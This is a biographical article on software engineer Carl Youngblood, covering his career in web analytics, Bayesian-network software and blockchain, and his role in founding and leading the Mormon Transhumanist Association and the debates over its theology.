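# Carl Youngblood: software engineer and co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association

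## Education and career as a software engineer

Carl Youngblood is an American software engineer who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and has been its president and CEO since 2021. The association is a US nonprofit that promotes the ethical use of technology and religion to extend human abilities. It is not part of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, in which Youngblood grew up.

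Members of that church call themselves Latter-day Saints. "Mormon" is a nickname that comes from the Book of Mormon, which they read as scripture alongside the Bible, and it also covers the wider tradition that began with Joseph Smith. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use science and technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond present limits. Latter-day Saints also teach that human beings can progress to become like God, which they call exaltation. In an abstract from a workshop on Mormon thought and engineering, collected in *Parallels and Convergences* (Bailey, 2009), the engineer Allen Leigh explained that Latter-day Saints believe God organized the earth out of existing material by means of natural laws. A believer who takes both teachings literally can, like Youngblood, see technology as part of how people become like God.

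Almost everything public about Youngblood's working life comes from him or from the association he runs. The fullest account of the early years is *Chatting with Carl Youngblood* (AkitaOnRails, 2007), an interview by a programmer who worked under him at the time. The later years are covered only by short biographies, several of them undated, so the order of some jobs has to be calculated.

### Brazil and university

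Youngblood got his first computer, a Commodore 64, at ten or twelve (he could not remember which), and by about 1990 he was using dial-up bulletin boards in Provo, Utah. He spent his first year of college studying clarinet performance, then went to Brazil as a missionary. *Carl Youngblood*, a contributor biography on Rational Faiths, dates his mission from 1994 to 1996.

He arrived with two months of Portuguese and spent the first four months teaching people in the streets and their homes, walking about 15 miles a day. The mission then moved him to its office in Campinas as historian, a secretarial post, and later to Marília to help open a new mission. He worked on the computer in both offices. He told AkitaOnRails that he helped design a database there that fell out of use as soon as he left.

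Back in Utah he changed subjects. In the interview he recalled choosing a double major in Portuguese and computer science, but the biographies, including the one that introduces the interview, list only a bachelor's degree in Portuguese from Brigham Young University. Rational Faiths adds a music minor. He probably studied a fair amount of computer science as an undergraduate without earning a degree in it.

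After some years in industry, Youngblood returned to Brigham Young University for graduate work in Portuguese, hoping to become a professor, and taught classes in the language. He kept taking on software projects, decided to "face the obvious" and moved to the computer science department. He eventually earned his master's degree at the University of Washington while working for Boeing. Neither of his degrees has a published year, but the dates of his jobs before and after the master's place it around the beginning of 2006.

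### From Omniture to Surgeworks

Youngblood has worked professionally as a software engineer since 1997, according to the notice for *An Introduction to Transhumanism*, a discussion he led in October 2014. His first job was writing Windows programs in C++. He then joined MyComputer.com, later renamed Omniture. *Carl Youngblood*, the Mormon Transhumanist Association's official biography, describes him as an early employee, and he recalled being one of the first.

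Omniture's business was web analytics, the measurement of what visitors do on a website. The site's owner puts a small piece of code on every page. When someone opens a page, the code sends the analytics company a record of the page, the time of the visit and the link that led there. The company compiles these records into reports that show the owner, for instance, which advertisement brought in buyers. Youngblood programmed in PHP, a language for generating web pages, and used a MySQL database.

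Youngblood saw trouble coming and left MyComputer.com during the dot-com crash. NetObjects had been about to buy the company, but NetObjects' share price fell so far that its total value was half the purchase price. The deal fell through and layoffs followed a couple of months after he left. The association's biography also mentions Adobe's acquisition of Omniture, which happened years later and was unrelated to his time there.

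His next employer was Legato Systems, where he wrote low-level Windows drivers that kept a second copy of data in sync with the first. When Legato closed its office in Orem, Utah, he went back to university and then joined Boeing, where he wrote C++ for a Defense Department project whose long timeline left him time to study. A friend then hired him as chief technology officer of Construction Capital Source, a Utah company that financed building work. He built its lending system in Ruby on Rails, a framework that provides the parts most websites need. The job lasted about a year and a half. The company lent only to people with excellent credit, but the collapse of the subprime mortgage market still scared its investors.

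By July 2007 he was "Rails Practice Manager" at Surgeworks, a consulting firm that wrote software for clients. He supervised all the firm's Rails projects and hoped to spend half his time coding, but proposals and cost estimates were taking up most of his time. By March 2009, when he spoke at the workshop whose program Bailey posted, his title was chief software architect.

### Bayesian networks and open-source work

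Youngblood had followed Ruby, the language Rails is written in, since 2000, mostly as a hobby. At the first RailsConf he met people who had joined the Ruby mailing list when he did and now ran their own companies. The difference, he told AkitaOnRails, was that they had published open-source projects and made a name for themselves while he had dabbled. So he took some code he had already written, spent a month or two making it usable by others, and released it as SBN, short for Simple Bayesian Networks. He presented it at a regional conference, MountainWest RubyConf 2007, and RubyEvents' *Carl Youngblood* has the 46-minute recording.

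A Bayesian network is a way of reasoning about uncertain facts that depend on one another. Each fact is a node. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and each node carries a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of its direct causes (its "parents"). The probability of any complete situation is then the product of the matching table entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

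Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings, a sprinkler runs on 10% of them independently of the rain, and the grass is wet exactly when at least one of these has happened. The grass is then dry on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of mornings and wet on 28%. Someone who sees wet grass should raise the probability of rain from 20% to 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability drops back to 20%, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the wet grass. A library such as SBN does this updating for networks too large to work out by hand.

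The tables grow quickly. A node with two parents, one with two possible states and the other with three, needs a row for each of the six combinations. Youngblood used a two-by-three example in *Module*, the library's reference documentation, to illustrate the code that lists combinations. Separate files handle inference (working out probabilities from evidence) and learning. In the introduction to the code on GitHub, Youngblood recommended these networks for "making intelligent decisions based on collected data". The copyright notice there runs from 2005 to 2011, while the one in the documentation runs from 2005 to 2007, so he seems to have kept maintaining the library for some years after the talk.

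He was also a part-owner of Confreaks, a company he and some colleagues set up to record technical conferences, and he was working on its recording of MountainWest while preparing his own talk. Greg Kofford Books' *Carl A. Youngblood*, a publisher's note on a contributor, describes him as an active participant in the open-source community. The SBN project supports this description, though there are no figures for how many people used it.

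### Cisco, The World Table and Divvy

An undated Rational Faiths biography lists Youngblood as working in England for Cisco Systems, the networking equipment maker. It credits him with more than fifteen years as a software engineer, which dates it to 2012 or later if counted from 1997. *Mainframe (MFT) ICO Analysis* (Bugaj, Jedd and Tartakovsky, 2018), a report for investors on a start-up he had joined by then, gives his rank at Cisco as senior engineer and his time there as five years. He was still at Surgeworks in March 2009 and had another employer in Utah by October 2014, so five years at Cisco would just fit between the two. What he worked on at Cisco cannot be established.

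In Utah, Youngblood worked for The World Table, in Orem, where he was chief information officer in October 2014. Mainframe (2018), in a press release about hiring a later World Table executive, described the product as an online platform for public engagement that promoted and measured two-way exchange between publishers and their communities. Bugaj and colleagues listed Youngblood as the company's chief technology officer for a year. Either he changed titles or one of the two listings is imprecise.

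According to the same investors' report, Youngblood spent a year at Podium as a senior software engineer and a year at DivvyPay as vice president of engineering. DivvyPay, which did business as Divvy, sold software that businesses used to make payments and track expenses. TechBuzz, a Utah technology news site, dates the company's founding to 2016. Youngblood has said he began working full-time on blockchains in about 2017, so his year at Divvy would have been 2016 to 2017, and his year at Podium was most likely just before that.

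The association's biography describes Youngblood as a "founding engineering leader" at Divvy and the company as a unicorn, a start-up worth at least a billion dollars. The dates and his job title are consistent with the first claim, and the second is true. TechBuzz reported Divvy's unicorn status in March 2021 and, two months later, an agreement by Bill.com to buy the company for $2.5 billion. Utah State University's *Entrepreneur Alex Bean Inspires Students With Insights on Business, Risk, Success*, an article on a talk by one of Divvy's founders, gives the same price. But Youngblood had left about four years earlier, so he helped to build the engineering side of a company that became very valuable after his departure, which is less than a reader might infer from the biography.

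### Blockchain work

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers, which follow shared rules to agree on each new entry without a central authority. Youngblood came across the idea in early 2010, when he read the paper that introduced Bitcoin. In the biography for a May 2021 lecture, *An Introduction to Amazon Managed Blockchain*, Youngblood (2021) also recalled a "sad lesson" about backing up his digital wallet, and early London meetups for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. The London meetups are consistent with his years at Cisco.

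Youngblood's first full-time blockchain job was as chief technology officer of Mainframe, a start-up in Salt Lake City. Mainframe originally planned to build a messaging network that nobody could censor or spy on. Encrypted messages would travel between users' machines by routes that were hard to trace, and users would earn digital tokens for relaying them. The company set out to raise 30,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, by selling half of its ten billion tokens. Bugaj and colleagues counted Youngblood among Mainframe's software engineering experts but concluded that nobody on the team had expertise in blockchain development. Their conclusion sounds harsher than his own account but is compatible with it, since he had followed the technology for eight years but worked on it full-time for perhaps one. By November 2018 Mainframe was presenting itself as a platform for building decentralized applications,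 which is also how Youngblood later summed up his work there.

Youngblood's next venture, or possibly a parallel one, was Blockscale, which ran infrastructure for the Tezos blockchain. According to his lecture biography, he helped launch and maintain the network as Blockscale's co-founder. Tezos relies on "proof of stake", in which people put up tokens as a bond in order to check transactions and add new entries, and the network pays them in further tokens. Tezos users call this work baking. It has to start as soon as the network does, but under the terms in the Tezos Foundation's *Tezos Betanet Launch*, outsiders could begin baking only after about three weeks, so the early network presumably depended on machines that the foundation had arranged.

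The independent evidence on Blockscale concerns Luke Youngblood rather than Carl. The Block's *Coinbase is looking to tap into a red-hot crypto service* identifies Luke as Blockscale's founder and CEO and reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase hired him. Coinbase told its clients that Luke had built the Tezos Foundation's staking infrastructure in 2018 and would develop similar products for the exchange. *Coinbase Leads Wall Street to Brave New World of Crypto Staking* (Allison, 2019) reported on 29 March that Coinbase had opened a Tezos service for institutions, and The Block's *Coinbase launches a staking service for institutional clients; starting with Tezos* credited Luke with helping to lead the effort.

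According to the association's biography, Blockscale was "eventually contracted into Coinbase". The two companies clearly had a connection, but The Block reported that Coinbase hired one man, not that it signed a contract with his firm, and did not mention Carl Youngblood. The only sources for Youngblood's role as co-founder of Blockscale are his own biography and the association's. That is no reason to think the claim false, since small companies leave few records, but the contract is unconfirmed.

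From about 2019, Youngblood worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In 2021 he described himself as a blockchain specialist there, and the association gives his title as senior solutions architect for Amazon Managed Blockchain. A solutions architect helps customers design systems around a company's products.

The product exists because taking part in a blockchain is laborious. A business that wants to read from Ethereum or write to it needs a node, a computer that holds a copy of the ledger and stays in constant contact with the other nodes. Someone has to set up the node, keep it synchronized, and repair it when it fails. Rahul Pathak, the AWS manager responsible for blockchain, told SiliconANGLE (2018) that the existing frameworks were "just super complicated to use". With a managed service, Amazon runs the nodes and the customer pays to use them. In 2021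 the service covered two systems: Ethereum, which is open to anyone, and Hyperledger Fabric, which lets a group of organizations run a private ledger among themselves.

Youngblood's lecture went through sample designs for both and described what some customers had built. He also wrote for the AWS blog. *Deploy an Ethereum node on Amazon Managed Blockchain* argues that developers can build applications without maintaining reliable nodes themselves. His work at AWS is the best documented of his later jobs, since the company published the post under his name.

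AWS is Youngblood's most recent employer with a known date, May 2021. The association's biography lists the job but does not indicate whether or when it ended. In March 2022 he opened the association's annual conference with a talk that explained blockchains, *Conference Intro and Web3 and the Promise of Decentralized Governance* (Youngblood, 2022). His current employer as an engineer, if he has one, cannot be established.

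## How he came to transhumanism and helped found the association in 2006

Youngblood came to transhumanism through friends from church. Bryan Johnson, who later founded the payments company Braintree, knew Lincoln Cannon from an earlier congregation and introduced him to Youngblood. Cannon was a software engineer with degrees in philosophy and business. He and Youngblood first met after elders quorum, a Sunday class for men, according to a 2017 Good Men Project article. In 2020, Cannon said they had met 15 to 20 years earlier, which would be between 2000 and 2005. Johnson sold Braintree for $800 million in 2013, and by 2025 he was spending $2 million a year trying to slow and even reverse his aging, Religion Watch reported in *On/File* (2025).

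### The discussion group

Cannon invited most of the future founders who lived nearby to his home, and they began meeting monthly. In *MTA podcast*, a conversation with Cannon and another founder, Joseph West, Youngblood (2020) recalled that many in the group were frustrated with parts of the religion they had grown up in. He valued the group as a place where he could try out a half-formed idea without alarming anyone. West remembered the members as science fiction fans who were heavily influenced by the novelist Orson Scott Card and wanted more from their religion than church was giving them. All three agreed that the arguments could get heated.

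The group was bothered most that they acted on many Mormon teachings but hardly at all on the ones about the future: resurrection, immortality, the renewal of the earth, and the creation of new worlds. They concluded that science and technology were the most obvious ways people already act on such hopes, for example by fighting disease, and decided to start an organization to promote them. Cannon (2007), in *Independent Mormon Transhumanists*, dated these talks to about 2004. He wrote that if the friends had organized straight away, they might have called themselves the Foundation for Immortality and Resurrection Science and Technology, or FIRST.

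At that point they had never heard the word "transhumanism". Cannon came across it while they were working out what sort of organization to create. In an exchange he published as *The New Yorker on Mormon Transhumanism* (2016), he told Dawn Chan, who wrote about the association for The New Yorker, that he found it through two websites. One belonged to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts technological change. The other, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was about the simulation argument, which concerns the odds that our world is a computer simulation. West remembers Cannon recommending Bostrom's paper as being more or less about "worlds without end", a scriptural phrase. They then noticed that Bostrom had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's international body.

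### What persuaded Youngblood

Youngblood said in 2020 that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" was one of the ideas that had influenced him most. Kurzweil argues that technology advances exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next.

He gave a more religious explanation to The Good Men Project. Transhumanism struck him as a kind of technological paradise on earth. Mormonism is a young religion and has kept much of its early expectation of the Millennium, the thousand years of peace after Christ's return, so he was already familiar with the idea of a renewed earth or of people living to the age of a tree. The group began to wonder whether scientific progress was part of a joint effort between God and humanity, and whether some of the prophecies would stay unfulfilled unless people worked to fulfill them.

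Youngblood saw a precedent in Latter-day Saint family history work. Church members trace their ancestors so that living members can be baptized on behalf of the dead, and they call people who do this "saviors on Mount Zion". On this understanding, salvation already depends partly on human work. In 2020 he added that the miracles in scripture need not be magic. If God heals the sick and raises the dead through a better understanding of natural law, people might learn the same laws and help.

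A believer could accept the first half of this analogy without the second, because the church teaches that God commanded proxy baptism, while nobody claims a similar command to do research on aging. But the analogy does explain why transhumanism could seem to Youngblood like an extension of his religion rather than a rival to it.

### The founding, step by step

The friends disagreed about the name. West recalled a choice between "Utah" and "Mormon" Transhumanist Association, which he attributed to embarrassment about religion. Youngblood had doubts about "Transhumanist" because few people knew what transhumanism was, and he suggested something like "Mormon Science Foundation". They eventually decided that the strangeness of the name was useful.

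The association counts 3 March 2006 as its founding date. Cannon (2007), in *Happy Anniversary, Mormon Transhumanists!*, described that day as the start of the online community, and the website went up the same month. According to Cannon's *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association*, the group adopted a constitution in May (when it had 14 members), affiliated with the World Transhumanist Association in July, and presented its ideas to other Mormons in August at the symposium run by Sunstone, an independent Mormon magazine.

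The community started in March 2006, formally organized in May, and first appeared before an audience in August. The Good Men Project dates the founding to August, probably because its writer took the public debut as the beginning. The writer may instead have used the date of the association's legal incorporation in Utah, which happened at some point in the first year.

All 14 of those members count as founders. One was a woman, and one joined under the pseudonym Martin Wood. Cannon hosted the meetings, discovered transhumanism, became the first president and gave the first presentations. West helped to connect the simulation argument with Mormon belief. Youngblood's clearest contribution was to the paper for Sunstone. In a 2017 talk, *A Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association*, Cannon thought that Youngblood and a colleague, Bryant Smith, might also have suggested the group's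 first practical project. This was a team for Rosetta@home, which uses volunteers' idle computers to work out how proteins fold. By March 2007 the team ranked 261st of 4,711.

The Mormon group had to negotiate its affiliation with the World Transhumanist Association. In the late 1990s Bostrom had argued that religious transhumanists were unlikely to appear and would harm the movement if they did. Max More, another founding figure, replied that it was easy to imagine a Mormon transhumanist. Bostrom was on the association's board when the group applied in 2006, and Cannon has heard secondhand that Bostrom voted in favor. The group became the association's first religious affiliate.

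New leaders of the international body, which had renamed itself Humanity+, ended the affiliation in April 2010. But the Mormon association had been paying its voting members' Humanity+ dues, so those members could vote in the next board election. They asked every candidate about religious affiliates and backed the ones who were friendly to such groups. Humanity+ restored the affiliation in October.

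### The Declaration and the Affirmation

Members at least broadly endorse two statements. One, the Transhumanist Declaration, comes from the secular movement, and the version current in 2006 had seven points. It predicted that technology would radically change human beings, including their aging and the limits of their intelligence, and called for research into the consequences. It claimed that people have a moral right to extend their own abilities if they wish, and warned against needless bans and the extinction of intelligent life. It also called for forums for rational debate and expressed concern for all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds.

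A later version with eight points devotes more space to danger. It states that misused technology could destroy most of what people value, and makes reducing that risk an urgent priority. It also favors wide personal choice, whereas the earlier version asserted a moral right.

The founders wrote the Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation. *The Mormon Transhumanist Association*, a post on the conservative Latter-day Saint blog The Millennial Star, reproduces its original three points. Members seek the spiritual and physical exaltation of individuals and communities, according to their own wishes so long as these are not oppressive. They believe that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" for achieving this exaltation, including resurrection and the creation of worlds. They also accept a duty to use technology wisely, to prepare for its risks and to persuade others to do the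 same. The association amended the text in February 2016, and Cannon later recalled that it added two points and left the original three unchanged.

The word "among" matters because, as Cannon explained to Youngblood in 2020, science and technology are not enough without ethics. The Millennial Star's writer noticed that only 73% of members were theists and wondered how the others could affirm the phrase about God.

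### The paper behind the Sunstone article

The founders first set out their ideas in full in a paper that Youngblood wrote with Cannon, Brent Allsop, Christopher Bradford, Andrew West and Joseph West. They cancelled a camping trip to finish it before the 2006 symposium. Cannon joked in his 2017 talk that they had kept Youngblood up all night and that Youngblood had never forgiven him. In the edited text that Cannon later published, *Mormonism and Transhumanism* (Cannon, Allsop and colleagues, 2006) describes a Mormon view of the future, then a transhumanist one under matching headings, and then compares the two.

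They first compare two ways of dividing history. Latter-day Saints divide the past into dispensations, periods in which God gave people knowledge and authority. The present one, the "fullness of times", restores everything the earlier ones had. Kurzweil divides history into epochs. The fourth, human technology, builds on physics and chemistry, then biology, then brains. In both, the present builds on everything before it, knowledge grows faster and faster, and what people learn now prepares for something greater.

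Cannon and colleagues illustrate why acceleration surprises people with the story of a king who agrees to put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that. The king ruins himself because he judges the total by the first row. The first n squares hold 2ⁿ − 1 grains, which is 255 after one row, about 16.8 million after three, and about 18 quintillion on the full board.

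The evidence for acceleration on the Mormon side is uneven. The paper quotes a passage from the Gospel of Mark in which God shortens the days of affliction so that someone will survive, which has little to do with growing knowledge. A quotation from the church leader George Cannon, who spoke of God's work pressing forward with unnoticed rapidity, fits much better.

The second pairing is the Millennium and the technological singularity, a supposed future point when progress becomes too fast to predict or steer. Both would arrive soon, surprise most people, change human bodies, and allow people to live indefinitely. The paper cites the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil, who expected it around 2045.

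The similarity that mattered most to the founders was the idea that human work might help bring the change about. They relied on early leaders such as Brigham Young, who said that people with the right authority would resurrect others, much as they now perform temple ceremonies. The idea that people might resurrect one another comes from within the tradition, although laboratory work is very different from a temple ceremony. A larger difficulty is that the Mormon Millennium centers on the return of Christ, which the paper mentions without offering a transhumanist counterpart.

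Third, the paper pairs "worlds without end" with the simulation argument. If each original world eventually runs N simulated ones, each with as many inhabitants as the original, then someone who cannot tell which kind of world they live in should put the chance that it is simulated at N/(N + 1), or 99.9% if N is 1,000. So either we are almost certainly in a simulation, or civilizations like ours almost never run such simulations, because they die out, lack the ability, or don't want to. Cannon and colleagues added that the argument does not settle which is true.

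This case resembles Mormon teaching more closely than the other two do. The simulators might themselves be simulated, just as the apostle Orson Pratt taught that God had a Father, who had a Father before him. In both views, our creators were once something like us, and we might one day create worlds ourselves. But a simulator could be indifferent or cruel, and nothing in Bostrom's reasoning suggests otherwise. Cannon and Joseph West later tried to solve this problem with what they called the New God Argument.

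The paper also claims that each side has something the other lacks. Transhumanism offers Mormons practical work and a reason to hope that the Millennium can come without war and disaster. Mormonism offers transhumanists a moral purpose for wanting more power, respect for tradition, and an insistence that everyone should share in the benefits.

### From the magazine cover to the book

Sunstone put a version adapted for Mormon readers on its March 2007 cover, under the title "Transfiguration". The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2007) credited several members in its notice of the issue but didn't name them, and the magazine also gave only a general attribution. One reader, Samuel Holmes, found the anonymity suspicious and complained that transhumanism was no substitute for the gospel. Cannon (2007) replied in *Responding to No Substitute* that the authors had offered the editors a list of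 names and agreed with Holmes about the gospel. He added that power without charity was dangerous, and that they had founded the association partly to influence other transhumanists toward charity. Youngblood later named the cover and Chan's 2016 article in The New Yorker as the association's all-time highlights.

In March 2009 he presented the same material himself at the Claremont workshop on Mormon thought and engineering. His abstract, which Bailey posted, stresses the first pairing: God would reveal new knowledge and tools at an accelerating pace, and Mormon prophets had foretold advances much like those Kurzweil predicted. Youngblood also stayed up late setting up cameras to record the event.

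The workshop led to a book, *Parallels and Convergences* (2012), but accounts of Youngblood's part in it differ. Its publisher, Greg Kofford Books, lists him as a contributor. Cannon credits the relevant chapter, "Complementary Aspects of Mormonism and Transhumanism", to himself and Joseph West, while noting that they based it on the six-author paper. Youngblood helped write that paper, but it is less clear whether he worked on the chapter.

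### Is it Mormon?

Other Latter-day Saints had doubts from early on. In 2008 the association rented space on a Mormon-run island in the virtual world Second Life, but the owners evicted it within about two months. They objected to its links with Sunstone and thought its name implied a tie to the church. The association now says it uses "Mormon" to mean a religious tradition and culture, as historians do. A commenter on The Millennial Star compared transhumanism to the Tower of Babel, an attempt to reach heaven without God. Cannon replied that the fault at Babel was the builders' intent and manner, and that people build temples too.

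The most detailed objection came from Gregory Smith, a Canadian physician on the board of the Interpreter Foundation, which publishes Latter-day Saint scholarship. Smith (2018), in *What is Mormon Transhumanism?*, reviewed an introductory article of nearly the same name, Cannon's *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2015). That article contains an argument that Mormonism requires transhumanism:

1. God commands people to use the means he has ordained to take part in his work.
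2. Science and technology are among those means.
3. God's work is to help people become gods.
4. A god has a glorified, immortal body.

Cannon concluded that God commands people to use science and technology to help each other attain such bodies.

Smith argued that every premise misreads scripture or doctrine. He wrote that the second works only if it covers all technology, and God plainly does not command the use of poison or nuclear weapons. Cannon's scriptural examples did not persuade him either. Nephi builds a ship in the Book of Mormon, but he follows God's instructions rather than human shipbuilding. His family uses a compass called the Liahona, but they find it ready-made and it works by faith. Smith's most serious objection was about resurrection. Latter-day Saints believe that Christ has already secured it for everyone, so Smith argued that people need only repent, which faster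 computers do not help them do, and that resurrection does not need a research program.

Association members replied in the Interpreter Foundation's comments section that one article could not represent the whole group, and that the Liahona was obviously technology. Smith pointed out that he had explicitly said he was not treating the article as representative, and that Cannon needed examples of technology designed by humans. He was right on both counts, although the ship is a better example for Cannon, since Nephi does have to build it. The foundation had meant to pair a critical article with a favorable one by a president of the association, but according to Patheos' *What is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2018), the author took a new job, moved, and never delivered it.

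Cannon gave his fullest answer to objections of this kind later, without mentioning Smith. In *Mormon Transhumanism and the Church*, Cannon (2024) argues that grace and human effort work together, that Jesus told his disciples to raise the dead, and that technology without compassion will destroy humanity. He denies that transhumanists want salvation without Christ, writing that people take part in the Atonement by healing and reconciling with one another. This answers the charge that the movement neglects ethics, but it does less to show that God wants people to attempt resurrection through technology. Even Cannon and Wotherspoon had allowed, in *Transfiguration*, an abstract for a 2007 presentation, that scripture only hints at what people might need to do.

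Smith was addressing Cannon's account, not Youngblood's in particular. Much of what he wrote does not apply to the paper Youngblood worked on, which claims that the two views resemble and complement each other, not that one requires the other. Someone could reject Cannon's proof and still accept the Affirmation. Smith's objection about resurrection does apply to Youngblood, who has also described raising the dead as work that people might share with God. The Good Men Project reported in 2017 that the church had made no statement about the association, and Cannon knew of no member it had disciplined for transhumanist beliefs.

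## His offices in the association and his presidency since 2021

Youngblood was the association's chief information officer, vice president and chief operations officer before he became its president, and its voting members have elected him to the board at least three times. Nearly all the evidence comes from the association's dated announcements, which are brief and leave out some years.

### Board, officers and chapters

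The constitution of the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2006, last amended December 2024) provides for nine directors with three-year terms. The directors elect a president, a vice president, a secretary, a treasurer and any other officers they want, and can remove them at any time, with or without cause. An officer must be a voting member but need not be a director, and one person may hold several offices. The board does its business by email.

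Only members who pay annual dues can vote. Their elections begin on 1 April and last four weeks, with one week for nominations, two for discussion and one for voting. Voting members can also overturn a board decision if more than two-thirds of the votes cast go against it. The board and the members may then overrule each other in turn, but the members can ultimately prevail because more than two-thirds of all eligible voters can overrule even a unanimous board.

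Members used to elect the whole board, three seats a year, and Youngblood (2023) still described this system in *Annual director elections begin April 1*. Under the present constitution, members elect only three of the nine directors, one each year, and the board elects the other six. The 2024 amendment probably made this change, since one of its stated aims was more stable governance. The change makes the board more stable, but members can no longer replace most of the directors through elections alone.

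The association has local chapters that hold their own meetings. It had three chapters in January 2018, all in the United States. By the end of 2025 it had chapters in Provo, Nairobi, Yaoundé and Kampala, and perhaps elsewhere.

### Director, chief information officer and vice president

Youngblood won a seat on the board in April 2013. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Leadership Changes* (2013) mentions that he had been a director before, but the dates of that earlier service cannot be established. He was already chief information officer and kept the post while working for Cisco in Norway. The board met by email, so the distance probably didn't matter much.

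A year later the board made him vice president and chief operations officer in place of Christopher Bradford, another founder, and Nathan Hadfield became chief information officer. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Association Leadership Changes* (2014) dates this to May. Members re-elected Youngblood as a director in 2016 for a second term, to run until 2019, according to the association's *Wendy Smith, Carl Youngblood, and Don Bradley Elected to MTA Board* (2016). He was still vice president that November.

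The results of the 2018, 2019 and 2020 elections are missing, so it is unclear whether he stayed on the board when his term ended. The next result that names him is from April 2023, when *2023 Director Election Results* (Youngblood and Gardner, 2023) listed him among three winners whose terms began on 1 May. The constitution allows a president who is not a director, so he could have been president for two years by then without a seat on the board.

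### The leaders before him

Lincoln Cannon was both president and CEO for the association's first ten years. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Christopher Bradford elected new MTA President* (2016) reports that the board elected Christopher Bradford to both posts in March 2016. At the time, the constitution automatically made the president chief executive. That October, voting members removed the clause so that a president could appoint someone else as chief executive. The association's *MTA Constitution amended* (2016) gives flexibility as the reason.

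Within weeks, Bradford used the new power to appoint Blaire Ostler, a director who wrote about Mormonism, feminism and transhumanism, as CEO. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2016) announced that the board had approved the appointment unanimously. Ostler stepped down in January 2018, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2018) named Michaelann Bradley, who ran mental health programs at the charity United Way, as the next CEO.

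| Period | President | CEO |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to March 2016 | Lincoln Cannon | Lincoln Cannon |
| March to November 2016 | Christopher Bradford | Christopher Bradford |
| November 2016 to January 2018 | Christopher Bradford, at least at first | Blaire Ostler |
| From January 2018 | Not established | Michaelann Bradley, end date unknown |
| Since early 2021 | Carl Youngblood | Carl Youngblood |

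The announcements do not show when Bradford stopped being president or when Bradley stopped being CEO, so someone else may have led the association for a time before 2021. The known dates may also be imprecise, since Youngblood (2021), in *2021 Director Elections*, credited Ostler with 18 months as CEO, but the two announcements are only about 14 months apart.

Youngblood's own appointment is also poorly documented. The earliest dated evidence is *Lincoln Cannon to head Board of Advisors* (Youngblood, 2021), a notice from 17 April 2021 that lists him as president and Connie Packer as vice president. According to the notice, the board appoints the presidency, so the members did not elect him. If the association's biography is right that he took over in 2021, the board must have chosen him between January and mid-April. That was before the year's new directors took their seats, so Cannon and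 Ostler, who both left the board that spring, were probably among those who chose him.

The new board of advisors in that notice was one of his first projects. It consists of former directors and has no formal authority. Cannon was giving up his seat after fifteen years, and Youngblood and Packer asked him to organize the advisors, which let him stay involved without a vote on the board.

### Website and conferences

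The association launched a new website on 27 March 2023. In *Association launches new website*, Youngblood (2023) wrote that it combined essays, events, donations and membership accounts with longer versions of the association's introductory primers. According to the association's biography of him, he designed and built the site. He credited the animated artwork to a firm named Canopy Design, so his design work was presumably on the layout and the software. There is little reason to doubt that he built the site, since he had built websites for a living for years.

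The association held its first annual conference in April 2012, before Youngblood became president, with Cannon and the writer Giulio Prisco as featured speakers. The 2017 conference drew more than 100 people, a record at the time. Youngblood opened the 2022 conference. The 2024 conference, held in Provo on 13 April, was devoted to artificial intelligence and took its title, "The Glory of God Is Intelligence", from Latter-day Saint scripture. Benjamin Peters and Irina Rish gave the keynotes. *MTAConf 2024 Archives Now Available* (Youngblood, 2024) lists language models, consciousness, existential risk and the alignment of AI with human values among the topics.

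In 2025 the conference moved to October. Its theme was the renewal of the mind, and the program combined scientific research with spiritual practice. The speakers included Michael Ferguson, a Harvard neuroscientist who studies spirituality, and Randal Koene, who works on whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's workings in a computer. Thomas McConkie spoke about contemplation and faith.

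The next conference, "Signs and Wonders", followed six months later, in April 2026. The only evidence for it is the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *New Frontiers* (2026), an unfinished notice from 30 June that consists almost entirely of headings. The notice lists the conference in sequence with the year's monthly meetings, so it very likely took place. The headline also announces an expanded website, without describing the changes.

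### The 2025 invitations and Africa

*MTA Year-End Report* (Youngblood, 2025) gives the fullest account of a single year of his presidency. The association paid for, or at least put serious resources into, research by marketing specialist Kurt Manwaring on which groups respond best to its message and how to reach them. The research produced a plan for new website and podcast content. Its findings are not public, although the expanded website of 2026 may have resulted from it. Members also attended events outside their usual circle, including a summit on reproductive technology in Berkeley and a "Doomer Optimism" campout in Wyoming.

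One of the "historic invitations" in the report's title was to Organized Intelligence, a conference at the Church Office Building in Salt Lake City. Youngblood spoke there in early November 2025 about what Latter-day Saint scripture teaches on intelligence, and an apostle, one of the church's most senior leaders, addressed the same audience. Youngblood took the invitation as a sign that mainstream Latter-day Saints increasingly see the association's questions as worth discussing.

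He is probably right about the questions. Church leaders had independently taken up AI by the spring of 2024, when an apostle, Elder Gong, issued principles for its use, and the association had been discussing such subjects for years. The invitation to talk about intelligence was certainly a warmer reception than the eviction from Second Life in 2008, but it does not amount to church approval of transhumanism.

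Youngblood regarded a trip to Ivory Coast later that month as the highlight of the year. TransVision, an international transhumanist conference, was held in Africa for the first time, at Félix Houphouët-Boigny University in Abidjan on 27 and 28 November. Four American leaders of the association joined African colleagues from Nairobi. Youngblood spoke on speeding up African development through education, blockchains and religious communities. Cannon linked African ancestral wisdom to transhumanism, and Marcus Flinders, the association's chief legal officer, who had been a missionary in Abidjan, discussed what holds developing communities back. The visitors also spoke to young Latter-day Saints after a regional church meeting. According to Youngblood, a mission president there thought their message could encourage a more practical and active faith.

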